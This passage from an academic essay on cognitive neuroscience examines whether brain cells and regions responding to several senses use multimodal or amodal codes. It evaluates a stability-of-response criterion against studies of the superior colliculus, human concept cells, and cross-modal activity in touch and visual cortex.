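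Jeffrey Binder has made the most detailed case that the brain needs such cells. He thinks that conjunctive representations form a hierarchy in which each level combines more inputs than the one below. A high-level representation registers that several things occurred together but leaves out most of their details, which the brain can recover by reactivating the lower levels. Binder thinks a group of cells more likely represents a range of related concepts through different patterns of activity, and he doubts that the brain usually assigns a single cell to each concept.

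Part of his argument concerns what sensory features alone can't do. Someone who hears that a boy walked his dog in the park will probably assume that the dog was on a leash, although a leash neither looks nor sounds like a dog. Storing this association as links between every visual or auditory feature of dogs and every feature of leashes would be cumbersome. If each concept has a compact representation, the brain can link the two directly. Compact representations also help with assigning roles. To understand whether a girl hit a boy or the boy hit the girl, a person has to give each of them a role, and nothing in how the girl looks determines hers.

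Binder's neural evidence comes from a network of association areas that includes the angular gyrus, the precuneus and parts of the temporal and prefrontal cortex. As Barsalou summarises it, these areas are more active for words than for meaningless strings that resemble words, and for familiar names than for unfamiliar ones, and are also more active when people process a concept deeply. Binder takes this to mean that the areas represent combinations, since meaningful stimuli call up more of them. A sceptic could say that the areas are more active because meaningful stimuli give them more to retrieve.

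Barsalou calls what these areas do "multimodal compression". A compressed representation leaves out detail but still carries information about the experiences it came from, whereas an amodal symbol in his sense is arbitrary.

Suppose that larger animals have deeper voices. A cell could fire 5 times per second for a mouse, 20 for a terrier and 40 for a lion, whether the person sees the animal or hears it. Its firing rate compresses the animal's size and the pitch of its voice into one number, and anyone who knew the rule could estimate both from it. Another cell might fire 20 times per second for the mouse, 40 for the terrier and 5 for the lion. It also responds identically to sight and sound, but nobody could work out size or pitch from its rates without a list of which animal goes with which rate. Both cells meet the input criterion equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter would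 have to compare their responses across many animals as well as across the senses.

Barsalou cites work by Fernandino and colleagues, who found that association areas throughout the brain track the sensory and motor content of concepts. This fits compression better than an arbitrary code. But a code can vary in an orderly way with what it represents without being sensory, as voltage does in an analog computer. On the two axes that Kaup and colleagues propose, a response to several senses shows that a representation is modality-general, but not where it falls between analog and symbolic.

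Binder accepts that the difference between multimodal and amodal representations may fade at the top of the hierarchy. After enough combining, a representation could retain so little of the original experience that it would work like an arbitrary symbol. Barsalou expects most conjunctive representations to stop short of this. If Binder is right, the same association area might be multimodal at some levels and amodal at others, and the averaging in fMRI would make those levels hard to separate.

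### Sensitivity to sounds and actions

Some later studies try to separate the two possibilities by looking at what a region retains from each sense. Kuhnke, Kiefer and Hartwigsen (2020), in *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing*, call a region multimodal if it integrates at least two modalities and remains sensitive to each, and amodal if it receives input from the modalities but is insensitive to the differences between them. They count action as a modality alongside the senses.

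The researchers scanned 40 people while they read 192 German nouns. A quarter of the nouns were strongly associated with both sounds and actions, a quarter with sounds only, a quarter with actions only and a quarter with neither. Each participant did three tasks with the same nouns, deciding whether a string of letters was a real word, whether the word was strongly associated with sounds, and whether it was strongly associated with actions. The researchers also scanned the participants while they listened to sounds and moved their hands, to locate auditory and motor areas.

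Words associated with sounds produced more activity than other words when people judged sounds, and words associated with actions did so when people judged actions. Several regions showed both effects, including the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, the left posterior inferior parietal lobe (which contains the angular gyrus), and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Two areas that the researchers had first identified as auditory also responded to action words during action judgments.

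This supports Barsalou's suspicion about conjunction analysis. The posterior temporal region and the angular gyrus, or at least areas close to them, met Fairhall and Caramazza's supramodal criterion. In Kuhnke and colleagues' experiment, the two regions were sensitive to both sound and action, which makes them multimodal by that study's definition. A region can evidently respond to different cues and still register what kind of sensory experience a concept involves.

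The definition works less well as a test of format, because every word in the experiment was written. The researchers varied whether a word's meaning involved sounds, which is a matter of content. An amodal list of slots and values, like the one for the red car, could have an entry for sound. If a task made that entry relevant, the list would produce a different response to "thunder" than to "pillow".

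A lack of sensitivity is no easier to interpret. When participants only had to decide whether a string was a word, no region showed a significant effect of sound or action features. It would be odd to call the whole brain amodal on that basis, since the same regions were sensitive in the other tasks. Showing that a region is amodal in Kuhnke and colleagues' sense requires finding it insensitive in every relevant task, with measurements precise enough to detect an effect. The anterior temporal lobe, where many theorists place a hub for concepts, was not among the multimodal regions, so it is a candidate for an amodal region. But the only evidence is that no difference was found, in a part of the brain where fMRI signals are often poor.

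Other studies place the multimodal areas within a larger network but do not determine the format of their representations. *Task-Dependent Functional and Effective Connectivity during Conceptual Processing* (2021) describes convergence zones that integrate modality-specific features into increasingly abstract representations. It also notes that researchers rarely define terms such as "cross-modal" explicitly. According to *The role of the angular gyrus in semantic cognition* (2022), the angular gyrus lies where the visual, auditory and bodily processing streams meet, and its activity increases with the amount of meaning that people can extract from a stimulus. These findings are consistent with either a compressed multimodal code or an amodal one in the angular gyrus.

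More recent results are divided in the same way. Tong and colleagues, whom *From Multimodal Sensorimotor Integration to Semantic Networks* (2025) quotes, found information about multimodal experience throughout the network that people use to understand words. If no part of the network lacks such information, there is less room for a separate store of symbols, though the point about content applies here too. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026) studies brain patterns that are similar for a picture of a cat and the word "cat". The researchers say they do not try to establish whether such patterns are merely invariant across inputs or completely abstracted from them. That is sensible, since their decoders need only the invariance, but it means that better decoding won't by itself answer Barsalou.

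Machery takes response to several senses as evidence for amodality, "though not an operational definition". This seems right as an argument against a theory on which every representation belongs to a single sense. It has much less force against Barsalou or Binder, because their theories also lead us to expect cells and regions that respond to several senses, and a result favours one theory over another only if it is more likely when the first is true.

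Machery's complaint that nobody has explained how to tell multimodal systems from amodal ones is therefore still reasonable. Kuhnke and colleagues offer at least a procedure, but to answer the complaint they would need to show that a region sensitive to sounds uses a code derived from hearing, not just a description of sounds.

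## Stability of response as the criterion

Kuhnke and colleagues tried to tell multimodal regions from amodal ones by what each is sensitive to. Wajnerman Paz looks instead at how long a single cell's responses last and what makes them disappear. Wajnerman Paz concedes Barsalou's point that a cell can respond to input from several senses and still be part of a modal structure, either as a member of a distributed cell assembly or as a conjunctive cell.

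A visual neuron can belong to an assembly that also contains auditory neurons. A photograph of a dog makes it fire every time. A bark can make it fire too, but on Wajnerman Paz's account the neuron soon loses this response, plausibly because of how activity develops in an assembly. Only its response to visual stimuli lasts, so it is unimodal even though sounds can drive it.

Conjunctive cells respond stably to input from several senses, which makes them multimodal. Wajnerman Paz's example is the cells in the superior colliculus that combine information from different senses. Some cells in prefrontal cortex instead show adaptive coding, meaning that they can stop responding to input from any given sense when the task or context changes. Wajnerman Paz classes these cells as amodal because they have no stable relation with any type of input.

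We could decide what an alarm detects in much the same way. A siren that goes off whenever there is smoke is a smoke alarm, and one that reliably goes off for both smoke and burglars is a combined alarm. But if someone rewires the siren every morning, so that it responds to smoke on Monday and to an open door on Tuesday, it isn't really an alarm for either, even though it works each day.

If the proposal succeeds, it gives Machery the test he asked for, without requiring prior agreement about which brain areas are perceptual.

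### From proposal to procedure

An experimenter could classify a cell as follows:

1. Choose a content that several senses can deliver, such as dogs, and one stimulus for each sense, such as a photograph and a bark.
2. Present each stimulus many times on its own, and subtract the cell's usual firing rate from its rate during the stimulus.
3. Repeat the measurement later, with the same stimuli and the same task.
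4. Present the same stimuli during other tasks.
5. For each sense, divide the cell's weakest response by its strongest. A result near 1 means that the cell kept its response, and a result near 0 means that it lost the response somewhere.

The firing rates in this table are invented. Each cell fires 5 times per second when there is no stimulus.

| Cell | Stimulus | Day 1, no task | Day 3, no task | Day 3, "Is it an animal?" | Day 3, "Did it come from the left?" |
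|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Photograph | 30 | 29 | 31 | 28 |
| A | Bark | 20 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B | Photograph | 25 | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| B | Bark | 22 | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| C | Photograph | 24 | 23 | 27 | 5 |
| C | Bark | 23 | 24 | 26 | 6 |

Cell A's weakest response to the photograph is 23 spikes per second above its usual rate, and its strongest is 26, so the ratio is 0.88. Its ratio for the bark is 0, because the response had disappeared by the third day. Cell A is therefore unimodal and visual. Cell B's ratios are 0.90 for the photograph and 0.89 for the bark, so it is multimodal. Cell C responded well to both stimuli until the experimenter asked where they came from. Its ratios are 0 and 0.05, so it is amodal under the criterion.

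On day 1, all three cells responded to both the photograph and the bark, so a test that checked only for responses to more than one sense would have grouped them together. Cells B and C still responded alike on day 3 until the task changed, so the procedure has to include the other tasks.

The three-way classification leaves some decisions to the experimenter. One is how much of its response a cell must keep to count as stable, for example whether a ratio of 0.5 for sound is enough. Another is how to classify cells that only one sense ever drives. Suppose a cell fires for the photograph when the person is looking for animals, never fires for it during other tasks, and never responds to sounds. It has no stable relation with any sense, so the rule would class it as amodal, although only light can make it fire. To avoid this, an experimenter could reserve the amodal class for cells that respond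 to at least two senses in some condition.

### The superior colliculus

Many cells in the deep layers of the superior colliculus have overlapping receptive fields for different senses, so a flash and a noise from the same place activate the same cells. Barry Stein and Alex Meredith did much of the classic work on them. The usual measure of how a cell combines its inputs compares its response to both stimuli together with its response to the more effective one alone:

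enhancement = (combined response − best single response) ÷ best single response × 100

Stein, Burr and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic confusion regarding the development of multisensory integration*, reserve the term "multisensory integration" for cases in which the combined response differs significantly from the best single one. The combined response can be larger or smaller, and it may be smaller when a flash and a noise come from different events. In an experiment they describe, cats had to approach a light, a sound or both. The cats performed 94% to 168% better with both than with the more effective cue alone, depending on the location.

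*Predictability alters multisensory responses by modulating unisensory inputs* (2023) gives typical figures from 50 cells in two anaesthetised cats. On average, a noise produced 3.9 impulses, a bar of light 3.6, and the two together 8.6, more than the sum of the separate responses. Putting these averages into the formula gives an enhancement of about 121%. This is a slight overestimate, because some cells respond more to light than to sound, so the average of the cells' best single responses is higher than 3.9.

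The formula can also show enhancement in a cell that does not combine its inputs. Suppose a flash produces 2 impulses on half of the trials and 6 on the other half, and a noise does the same, so that each averages 4. A cell that always followed the stronger input would produce 2 impulses on a quarter of the combined trials and 6 on the rest, which averages 5. The formula would give an enhancement of 25%. The 2023 study therefore used the expected maximum of the two single responses as its baseline. The average enhancement was still 67%, and 47 of the 50 cells showed a significant effect. The researchers had looked for cells suited to their question, so the proportion in the whole structure is lower.

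The main experiment tested whether repetition affects the whole cell or only one of its inputs. Each trial began with three identical stimuli half a second apart. The fourth was either the same again or different, for example a light after three noises. Repeating the noise roughly halved the average response to it, and the drop was significant in 28 cells. Of these, 17 responded to the light as usual, 8 responded less and 3 responded more. If the cells themselves had become less excitable, their response to the light should have fallen too. When the fourth stimulus was a light and a noise together, the response of these 28 cells fell by 2.8 impulses on average. The researchers conclude that repetition acts on the visual and auditory inputs separately, before the cell combines them.

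This pattern fits the description of the cells as multimodal, because each sense still contributes separately. It is also compatible with an amodal code. A cell that held an arbitrary symbol and received signals from visual and auditory areas would show the same pattern if the repetition affected those areas or their connections to the cell.

According to Stein and colleagues, an integrated signal is hard to separate into the contributions of the individual senses. Kaup and colleagues' definition of "modal" excludes merged components, so by that definition the output of these cells may not be modal, even though the inputs are.

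The study supports only part of Wajnerman Paz's claim that the cells respond stably. Their responses didn't change significantly between the first five trials and the last five. But an anaesthetised cat performs no task, so the recordings can't show whether the responses would stay stable if the task changed, the comparison that separated cells B and C.

### Concept cells

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person or thing in many different forms. The Oprah Winfrey cell is one example, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two more from the work of Quian Quiroga and colleagues. A cell in the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer voice pronouncing it, but to no other picture, text or sound. Another cell responded to the actress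 Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. Smell can also be one of these forms. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the piriform cortex, an early stage of smell processing, that responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and the written word.

Many researchers regard cells that respond the same way across the senses as the most abstract cells known. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (2017) presents them as evidence that the cognitive system is entirely abstract. Under the stability criterion, their classification as modal or amodal depends on whether their responses stay the same when the task changes.

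Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with nine epilepsy patients. For each patient, they first found two people, or sometimes places, that the patient's neurons responded to. Then they taught the patient four short stories, two about each person or place. Each story had its own time, place and event. In one, the narrator runs into the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Falls at Christmas, and Chan compliments the narrator's shirt. Later the patients saw only the picture for the time of each story and had to tell the rest from memory. They also looked at all the pictures without having to remember anything.

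While the patients were learning the stories, 33 of the 737 recorded units (single cells or small groups of cells that the electrode couldn't separate) distinguished between the two people or places. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about the same person. When the patients just looked at the pictures, 31 of the 33 responded significantly to the same person or place, and the other two came close to significance. A decoder that used all the recorded cells identified the person correctly 84% of the time during learning. It identified the story correctly 46% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

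One cell in the hippocampus responded to the Argentinian television host Diego Topa. Its firing rate rose from a baseline of about 5 spikes per second to about 30 when the patient looked at his picture and to about 25 when he appeared in a story, whichever story it was. Subtracting the baseline gives responses of 25 and 20, and so a ratio of 0.8 in the procedure above. If the cell also responded to his spoken name with similar stability, it would be multimodal, like the cells in a cat's superior colliculus.

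Failing to find a difference between a cell's responses to two stories is weak evidence that the responses are the same, since the data might be too noisy. Showing that a cell is stable therefore requires a test of equivalence, in which researchers decide how small a difference must be to be negligible, then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Rey and colleagues also ran tests of this kind. In at least 95% of the cases where they had found no significant difference, the responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent.

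Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, changed the task more often. In each trial, 16 patients read a question such as "Bigger?", "Brighter?" or "Like better?", saw two pictures one after the other, and chose the one that best answered it. The same four pictures appeared with each of the five questions. The researchers recorded 3,109 cells, of which 597 responded differently to different pictures. The question had no significant overall effect on the firing of 524 of these, but it did affect the other 73. Only 50 of all the recorded cells responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

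Three cells show how the criterion would work. One fired for a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was, so its response is stable. Another always fired for a hamburger, but more strongly when the question was which thing the patient had last seen in real life, so its class depends on the cut-off. A third fired for a train only when the question was about the brightness of the image. If the train cell also responded to a train's whistle under the brightness question, the criterion would make it amodal. The biscuit cell would be modal, although it is a much better candidate for a concept.

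The comparison between species is similarly odd. Rey and colleagues note that hippocampal cells in rodents and monkeys tend to change their responses when the environment or the task changes. So, if they respond to several senses, these cells would be more likely than the human cells to qualify as amodal. Yet Rey and colleagues suggest that the human cells are better suited to generalising across situations and to thinking about something apart from any particular circumstances. Most amodal theorists would expect an amodal code to do these things.

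### Can the criterion be saved?

Wajnerman Paz could accept that concept cells are multimodal. If a cell responds to Oprah Winfrey however she is presented, this shows that the cell's content is about her, but leaves open whether its format is modal or amodal. Barsalou should welcome this answer, since it would make concept cells an extreme case of multimodal compression.

But this reply puts concept cells in the same class as cells in the superior colliculus, which respond to sensory input very differently. A colliculus cell responds to a wide range of lights and noises as long as they are in the right place. Both sight and hearing register location, and the cell's response depends on it in the same way for both. The Oprah Winfrey cell responds to her face and to her written name, which are both seen but share no relevant visual property, and it responds to almost no other face or name.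 Its stable relation is to a person whom the patient can see, read about or hear mentioned, rather than to sight. The criterion doesn't separate the two cases, because it depends only on whether the response to something seen persists.

A refined criterion would require that the response vary in a stable way with some sensory property. Colliculus cells would meet it. Weaker responses to related things might help show whether concept cells do too. The Oprah Winfrey cell also fired for Whoopi Goldberg, and *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* notes that the liquorice cell responded to anise. The code keeps something sensory if these weaker responses follow how similar things look or smell, but probably doesn't if they follow what people associate with each other, such as two famous actresses. The anise example alone can't settle this, because anise both smells like liquorice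 and is an ingredient of liquorice candy.

The main problem, though, is that the stability of a cell's response does not determine what kind of code it uses. The imaginary cell described earlier, whose firing rates for a mouse, a terrier and a lion follow no order of size or pitch, could respond this way for years and in every task. It would then count as multimodal under the stability criterion, although its code is as arbitrary as a word. Conversely, a cell whose rate rises smoothly with the size of the animal and the depth of its voice might fire only when the person is judging danger. It would count as amodal, even though its rate carries sensory information whenever it is active.

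Wajnerman Paz can reply that a cell's format consists in its relation to the inputs, and that an arbitrary list is one way of having such a relation. This position is coherent, but anyone who, like Barsalou, distinguishes amodal symbols from modal ones by their arbitrariness is using a different criterion. The two sides would agree about every recording and still classify the cells differently.

The criterion still has a more modest use despite these objections. In the Minds Online discussion of his talk, Machery suggests extending his search for fallible signs to the difference between multimodal and amodal formats. Instability across tasks could be such a sign. If a cell that responds to several senses often stops responding to all of them, this is some evidence that it isn't part of any sensory pathway. Stability is much weaker evidence that a cell is part of one, since an amodal symbol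 for dogs should also respond to dogs consistently across tasks if it is to be of much use in reasoning.

A defender could also point out that the stability results for concept cells come mainly from pictures. In the story experiment, a computer voice read out the sentences that accompanied the pictures for most patients, but the researchers didn't test the response to a spoken name alone in each task. Bausch and colleagues showed only pictures during their comparison task. In the 2026 study of concept neurons during sleep, only about a quarter of the cells that responded to a single picture also responded to the written name. If the same proportion held in the story experiment, only about 9 of the 33 responsive units would also have responded to names. Concept cells might keep their responses to faces but lose their responses to names when the task changes, which would make them visual.

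This seems unlikely. In the story experiment, 16 of 22 cells also distinguished the people while the patients told the stories from memory, without looking at the person's picture. The cells' firing increased before the patient said the name. Because these responses occurred without current sensory input from the person, they don't count for or against a stable relation to any sense. But they suggest that the cells are not simply tied to the sight of a face.

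### How long, and across which tasks?

How a cell is classified can depend on how long the experimenter waits between measurements. The 28 colliculus cells with a significant drop lost an average of 70% of their response to the noise after only three repetitions, and the fourth noise came 1.5 seconds after the first. With a cut-off of one half, many of these cells would count as having lost their response to sound but kept their visual response, and so would be classified as visual. That is clearly wrong, because the response to the first noise of each trial was stable throughout the session. Experimenters therefore have to compare responses that follow the same recent stimulation and let the cell recover between measurements.

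The same cells would also fail the stability criterion over a longer period. Stein and colleagues report that the number of colliculus cells responding to several senses increases as a kitten grows. One cell from a 20-day-old kitten responded no more to a combined stimulus than to the better of the two single stimuli, whereas some cells at 30 days already integrated the senses. This development depends largely on experience. If "stable" meant unchanging over a lifetime, few colliculus cells would count as multimodal. Concept cells wouldn't qualify either, because a cell's response to a particular person, such as Diego Topa, is not present at birth.

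Between these extremes, the recordings often don't settle the question. The electrodes in the story experiment stayed in place for seven to ten days, so concept cells might change over months without anyone having seen it. Some cells in sensory cortex gradually change their responses to the same stimuli over days or weeks, and a strict rule about time would classify these cells as amodal too. A sensible rule would require a response to last much longer than the activity of a cell assembly, but not permanently. That still leaves a wide range of possible minimum durations, and the classification of some cells would depend on the choice.

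The range of tasks raises a different problem. A single task in which a cell stops responding to every sense is enough to show that its response isn't stable, but no number of tasks can prove that it is, since the cell might stop responding in the next one. The classification of a cell as multimodal is therefore always provisional, and more cells will move into the amodal class as researchers try more tasks. If any condition were allowed, every cell would end up there, because people close their eyes, fall asleep and stop paying attention.

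One way to limit the range is to count only the conditions in which the brain still registers the stimulus. The experimenter could check this by asking about the stimulus afterwards, or by recording from an early sensory area at the same time. This would exclude closed eyes and sleep. A cell that stopped responding to a picture the person could accurately describe would still count as unstable. The train cell is probably one of these, since the patients saw the same train under every question. But before calling such a cell amodal, the experimenter would have to repeat the test in each of the other senses, using the same content and tasks and checking that the person had heard or smelled the stimulus. Neither the recordings from cats nor those from patients met all of these requirements.

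## Sensory cortex: other senses and abstract categories

The stability criterion should be easiest to apply in the primary sensory areas, where signals from each sense first reach the cortex. Modal and amodal theorists agree that primary touch cortex serves touch and primary visual cortex serves vision, so a good criterion should classify most cells there as unimodal. Yet some touch cells respond to things an animal sees but does not touch, and activity in the visual cortex of blindfolded people varies with the sound they hear.

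### Touch cells that respond to sights

Yong-Di Zhou and Joaquín Fuster trained monkeys to look at a visual cue, wait, and then choose by touch the object that went with it. In *Neuronal activity of somatosensory cortex in a cross-modal (visuo-haptic) memory task* (1997), they reported that some cells in touch cortex reacted to the cue, before the monkey had felt the object. Some cells stayed active during the delay, and in some of those the activity depended on which cue the monkey had seen.

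In a 2000 follow-up, they found that most of the touch cells that responded to a cue also responded to the object it stood for. Some cells that fired more for one cue than for another also fired more for the matching object. General excitement about the coming reward can't easily explain this, because it should raise a cell's firing equally for every cue.

A cell assembly explains these responses without any new kind of code. The monkey repeatedly sees a cue and soon afterwards feels a particular object, so the cells for the two become linked, until the cue alone activates the touch cells. As Barsalou's theory predicts, seeing the cue then partly re-enacts the feel of the object.

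There are also two reasons why the response to the cue might fade in an assembly. Within a trial, once the cue disappears, the touch cells depend on activity circulating in the assembly, which dies away unless something sustains it. Over days, the connections can weaken if the cue keeps appearing without the object. If each such appearance weakens a connection by a tenth of its current strength, then after seven of them it has 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of its original strength. The response to the object itself doesn't depend on these connections, because signals from the skin reach the touch cells by a separate pathway.

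Wajnerman Paz needs this contrast to classify such cells as unimodal, but the recordings only partly support it. Some cells kept responding after the cue had gone, so the activity doesn't always fade quickly. And as long as the monkey does the task, every cue comes before a touch, which should keep the connections strong. A better test would be to record from the same cells after the monkey had seen the cues without the objects for several weeks.

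It's also unclear what the activity during the delay represents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Persistent neuronal firing in primary somatosensory cortex*, recorded 585 touch cells in monkeys that did a similar task but didn't have to distinguish or remember the features of the cue. Many of the cells still changed their firing during the delay, and in some the change depended on the cue. The activity resembled what the researchers saw in more than 400 cells of monkeys that did have to remember. So a touch cell that stays active after a visual cue isn't necessarily storing the cue.

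Cells can acquire such responses quickly. In a Duke University experiment described in The O&P EDGE, a trade magazine about artificial limbs, two monkeys watched a virtual ball touch a computer-generated arm while something touched their own arms. When the experimenters stopped the real touches, cells in touch and motor cortex began responding to the virtual touch alone within minutes. These responses came 50 to 70 milliseconds later than those to real touch, which suggests that the signal took a longer route through the brain's visual areas.

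Something similar happens in visual cortex. *Cross-Modal Recruitment of Primary Visual Cortex by Auditory Stimuli* describes a study that counted active cells in monkeys using zif268, a gene that neurons switch on when they are active. Sounds alone activated extra cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that had spent about 45 minutes with sounds and sights together, but not in monkeys without this experience. The effect lasted about a day. That is much longer than a cell assembly stays active after one stimulus, but short compared with the same area's lasting response to light, so the response to sound would look stable if tested after an hour but not after a week.

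In people, such effects are difficult to separate from familiarity with the objects. *Cross-modal recruitment of sensorimotor cortices during a purely visual working memory task* (2026) describes a way to do this with invented objects that nobody has seen or felt before. Over three days, participants learned some objects only by sight and others only by touch, and received no training on a third set. The researchers scanned them before and after training, during a memory task in which they only saw the objects. If only touch training made the patterns in sensorimotor cortex more specific to particular objects, the experience of touch would have to be the cause. The untrained set is essential because participants' memory improved in all three conditions.

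### Comparing a vibration with a sound

Lemus and colleagues (2010), in *Do Sensory Cortices Process More than One Sensory Modality during Perceptual Judgments?*, found no such mixing between touch and hearing. They recorded from the primary areas for both senses while monkeys compared the frequencies of two stimuli, each either a vibration on the skin or a sound. Each area carried information only about its own sense, and only while the stimulus lasted, so some other part of the brain must have stored the first frequency until the monkeys could compare it with the second.

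This seems to contradict Zhou and Fuster, but a difference between the tasks could explain the results. Zhou and Fuster's monkeys had learned that a particular sight stood for a particular feel, so they could predict from what they saw what they were about to touch. Lemus and colleagues' monkeys had to compare the frequencies of a vibration and a sound, which could occur in any combination, so there was no fixed pair of stimuli whose cells could become linked. If this explanation is right, cross-modal responses in primary areas depend on learned associations, and animals can compare contents across the senses without such responses.

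People are very good at comparing frequencies across hearing and touch. In *Auditory clicks elicit equivalent temporal frequency perception to tactile pulses*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked 12 people to judge whether a train of clicks or a train of taps on the fingertip had the higher frequency. On average, clicks at 25 per second matched taps at 26.3 per second, 50 matched 49.8, and 100 matched 101.4. None of these differences was statistically significant.

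In another experiment, the pulses came in pairs 5 milliseconds apart, with a silent gap of 40 milliseconds between pairs. Each cycle lasted 45 milliseconds, so the train delivered about 22 pairs, or 44 single pulses, per second. The best match in both senses was 25 per second, the frequency that corresponds to the silent gap (1 ÷ 0.040). If people had judged frequency by counting pairs or pulses, the best match would have been about 22 or 44.

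Sharma and colleagues suggest that touch and hearing analyse timing in similar ways, which complicates the idea that each sense has its own format. If both senses represent frequency by the intervals between spikes, a cell later in the pathway could respond identically to taps and clicks without translation or a learned association. The response would be supramodal because the two sensory codes happen to have the same form. If an amodal format is one that belongs to no sense, this shared format wouldn't be amodal, because it belongs to both touch and hearing.

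### Sounds in early visual cortex

Most of the human evidence concerns visual cortex and comes from fMRI. Vetter, Smith and Muckli (2014), in *Decoding Sound and Imagery Content in Early Visual Cortex*, played birdsong, traffic noise and the sound of a talking crowd to blindfolded people with their eyes closed in a dark room. A decoder correctly identified the sound from activity in the first three visual areas (V1, V2 and V3) about 42% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. The same method worked very well in auditory cortex and failed in motor cortex, so the decoder wasn't just picking up a signal present throughout the brain.

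The effect is small, but it recurred in several groups of ten people. It was strongest in the parts of visual cortex that process the edges of the visual field, which receive more connections from auditory areas than the parts that process its centre. Overall, the sounds slightly reduced activity in the early visual areas, and the decoder relied on differences in the pattern of this reduction.

The obvious explanation is mental imagery, since someone who hears traffic may picture a street. Vetter and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which participants heard only the words "forest", "traffic" or "people" and imagined the sound together with a matching scene. The decoder could distinguish the imagined scenes from activity in V1. In V1 and V2, a decoder trained on real sounds also worked on imagined ones, and vice versa, so real and imagined sounds produced similar patterns.

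This transfer failed in auditory cortex, where the patterns evidently differ depending on whether a sound comes from the ears or is imagined within the brain. That is a difficulty for the re-enactment theory, which predicts that imagining a sound brings back some of the pattern of hearing it. Barsalou can answer that the reactivation is never complete and that the shared part may be too weak for fMRI to detect.

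Two further experiments gave the participants another task while the sounds played. Remembering a list of words made little difference. Assembling an imaginary figure out of cubes and rotating it mentally removed the effect from most of early visual cortex. This fits the idea that the sounds called up mental pictures, because the cube task also uses visual imagery. But the cube task was much more demanding than the word task, so it may have disrupted the signal by using up attention.

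A fifth experiment tested how specific the information was. Participants heard three sounds from people and three from inanimate sources. Two in each group suggested similar scenes, such as two recordings of traffic, and the third suggested a different one, such as an aeroplane taking off or children playing. A decoder trained on one recording each of traffic and people could classify the other recordings of traffic and people. A decoder trained on the second pair could also distinguish the aeroplane from the children. Decoding failed for the remaining combination. Vetter and colleagues conclude that visual cortex receives abstract, categorical information rather than a detailed picture.

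Their evidence counts against a detailed picture, since a picture of a motorway has little in common with one of an aircraft, but not against a schematic one. Barsalou's stored components are schematic, and a rough impression of human figures would fit both a crowd and a group of children. The third combination may have failed because the impressions were not similar enough.

Pollicina, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding semantic sound categories in early visual cortex*, used a wider range of sounds. They played 36 natural sounds to blindfolded participants and could distinguish living from non-living sources, as well as humans, animals, vehicles and objects, from activity in early visual cortex. With so many sounds, an accidental feature of one recording is much less likely to explain the result. But vehicles and animals also look different as groups, so a schematic visual code would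 allow the same distinctions.

### The same areas in people blind from birth

People blind from birth can't be picturing a street when they hear traffic, so Vetter, Bola and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment with eight such participants in *Decoding Natural Sounds in Early “Visual” Cortex of Congenitally Blind Individuals*. They couldn't map these participants' visual areas in the usual way, by showing patterns in different places, so they transferred the borders from maps of sighted people's brains.

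The decoder identified the sound 62% of the time in blind people and 42% of the time in sighted people, compared with 33% expected by guessing. In both groups, accuracy was higher in the regions that normally process the edges of the visual field. If visual imagery were essential, we would expect higher accuracy in sighted people, but it was lower.

The groups were scanned in different scanners, which makes a direct comparison risky. But a difference between scanners should have affected the whole brain, and the groups differed only in visual cortex, where accuracy was higher in the blind group, and in auditory cortex, where it was lower. Vetter and colleagues suggest that, without vision, the brain may spread its representation of sounds over both regions.

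A more important limitation is that the blind participants heard only one recording of each sound, so the decoder could have used differences in pitch or rhythm between recordings. The evidence that visual cortex receives categorical information therefore comes only from the sighted participants, who heard several recordings from each category. The result in blind people shows that information about sounds reaches early visual cortex without imagery, but not that this information is about categories.

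The result also doesn't show that sighted people use the same route. Early visual cortex in blind people takes part in reading Braille, locating sounds, remembering words and calculating, so it may process sounds differently than it does in sighted people. Even so, the result is a problem for the location test, which would classify a blind person's V1 as visual although it has never received a visual signal. The stability criterion gives a more sensible answer because it would classify the cells by what they reliably respond to, whether that is sound, touch or both.

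To separate touch from imagery, Sartin (2026) had blindfolded sighted people feel or imagine rings of three sizes, which they had never seen. Activity in V1 distinguished the sizes when participants felt the rings but not when they imagined them. So touch can affect V1 without deliberate imagery. Automatic imagery during touch is harder to exclude, and imagined sizes may produce a signal too weak to decode.

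### Feedback or local coding

Visual neurons may not represent a sound even if it changes activity in visual cortex. The change might reflect input from another area that has little effect on how the neurons fire, so Logothetis's warning about such input applies here too.

Cortical layers can help show where a response comes from, because signals from the sense organs mostly arrive in particular layers, while signals from other cortical areas tend to arrive in different ones. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* (2022) describes experiments in which people watched someone else's finger being touched. Activity increased in the part of primary touch cortex that represents the same finger, whether people saw the hand from their own viewpoint or someone else's. The increase was outside the layers that receive direct input from the skin, so the signals probably came from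 other cortical areas.

Even methods that measure neurons more directly can fail to separate the two. Researchers often make neurons in mice fluoresce when active and film the whole surface of the brain. *Cortical circuits for cross-modal generalization* (2025) points out that some of this light may come from the fibres of neurons whose cell bodies are in other structures. A visual area could light up when something touches the mouse's whiskers, even though the area's own cells were silent. The study avoided this problem by imaging single cell bodies in many areas of the cortex.

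Feedback can also change how strongly a cell responds to input from its own sense. *Attentional modulation of multisensory integration across the cortical hierarchy* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people saw two pairs of moving lips and heard speech that matched one pair. Attending to the matching lips produced more activity in V1 and V2 than attending to the other pair, although the sights and sounds were the same. A neuron that fires more for lips when the words match them would still be unimodal if words alone had no effect on it.

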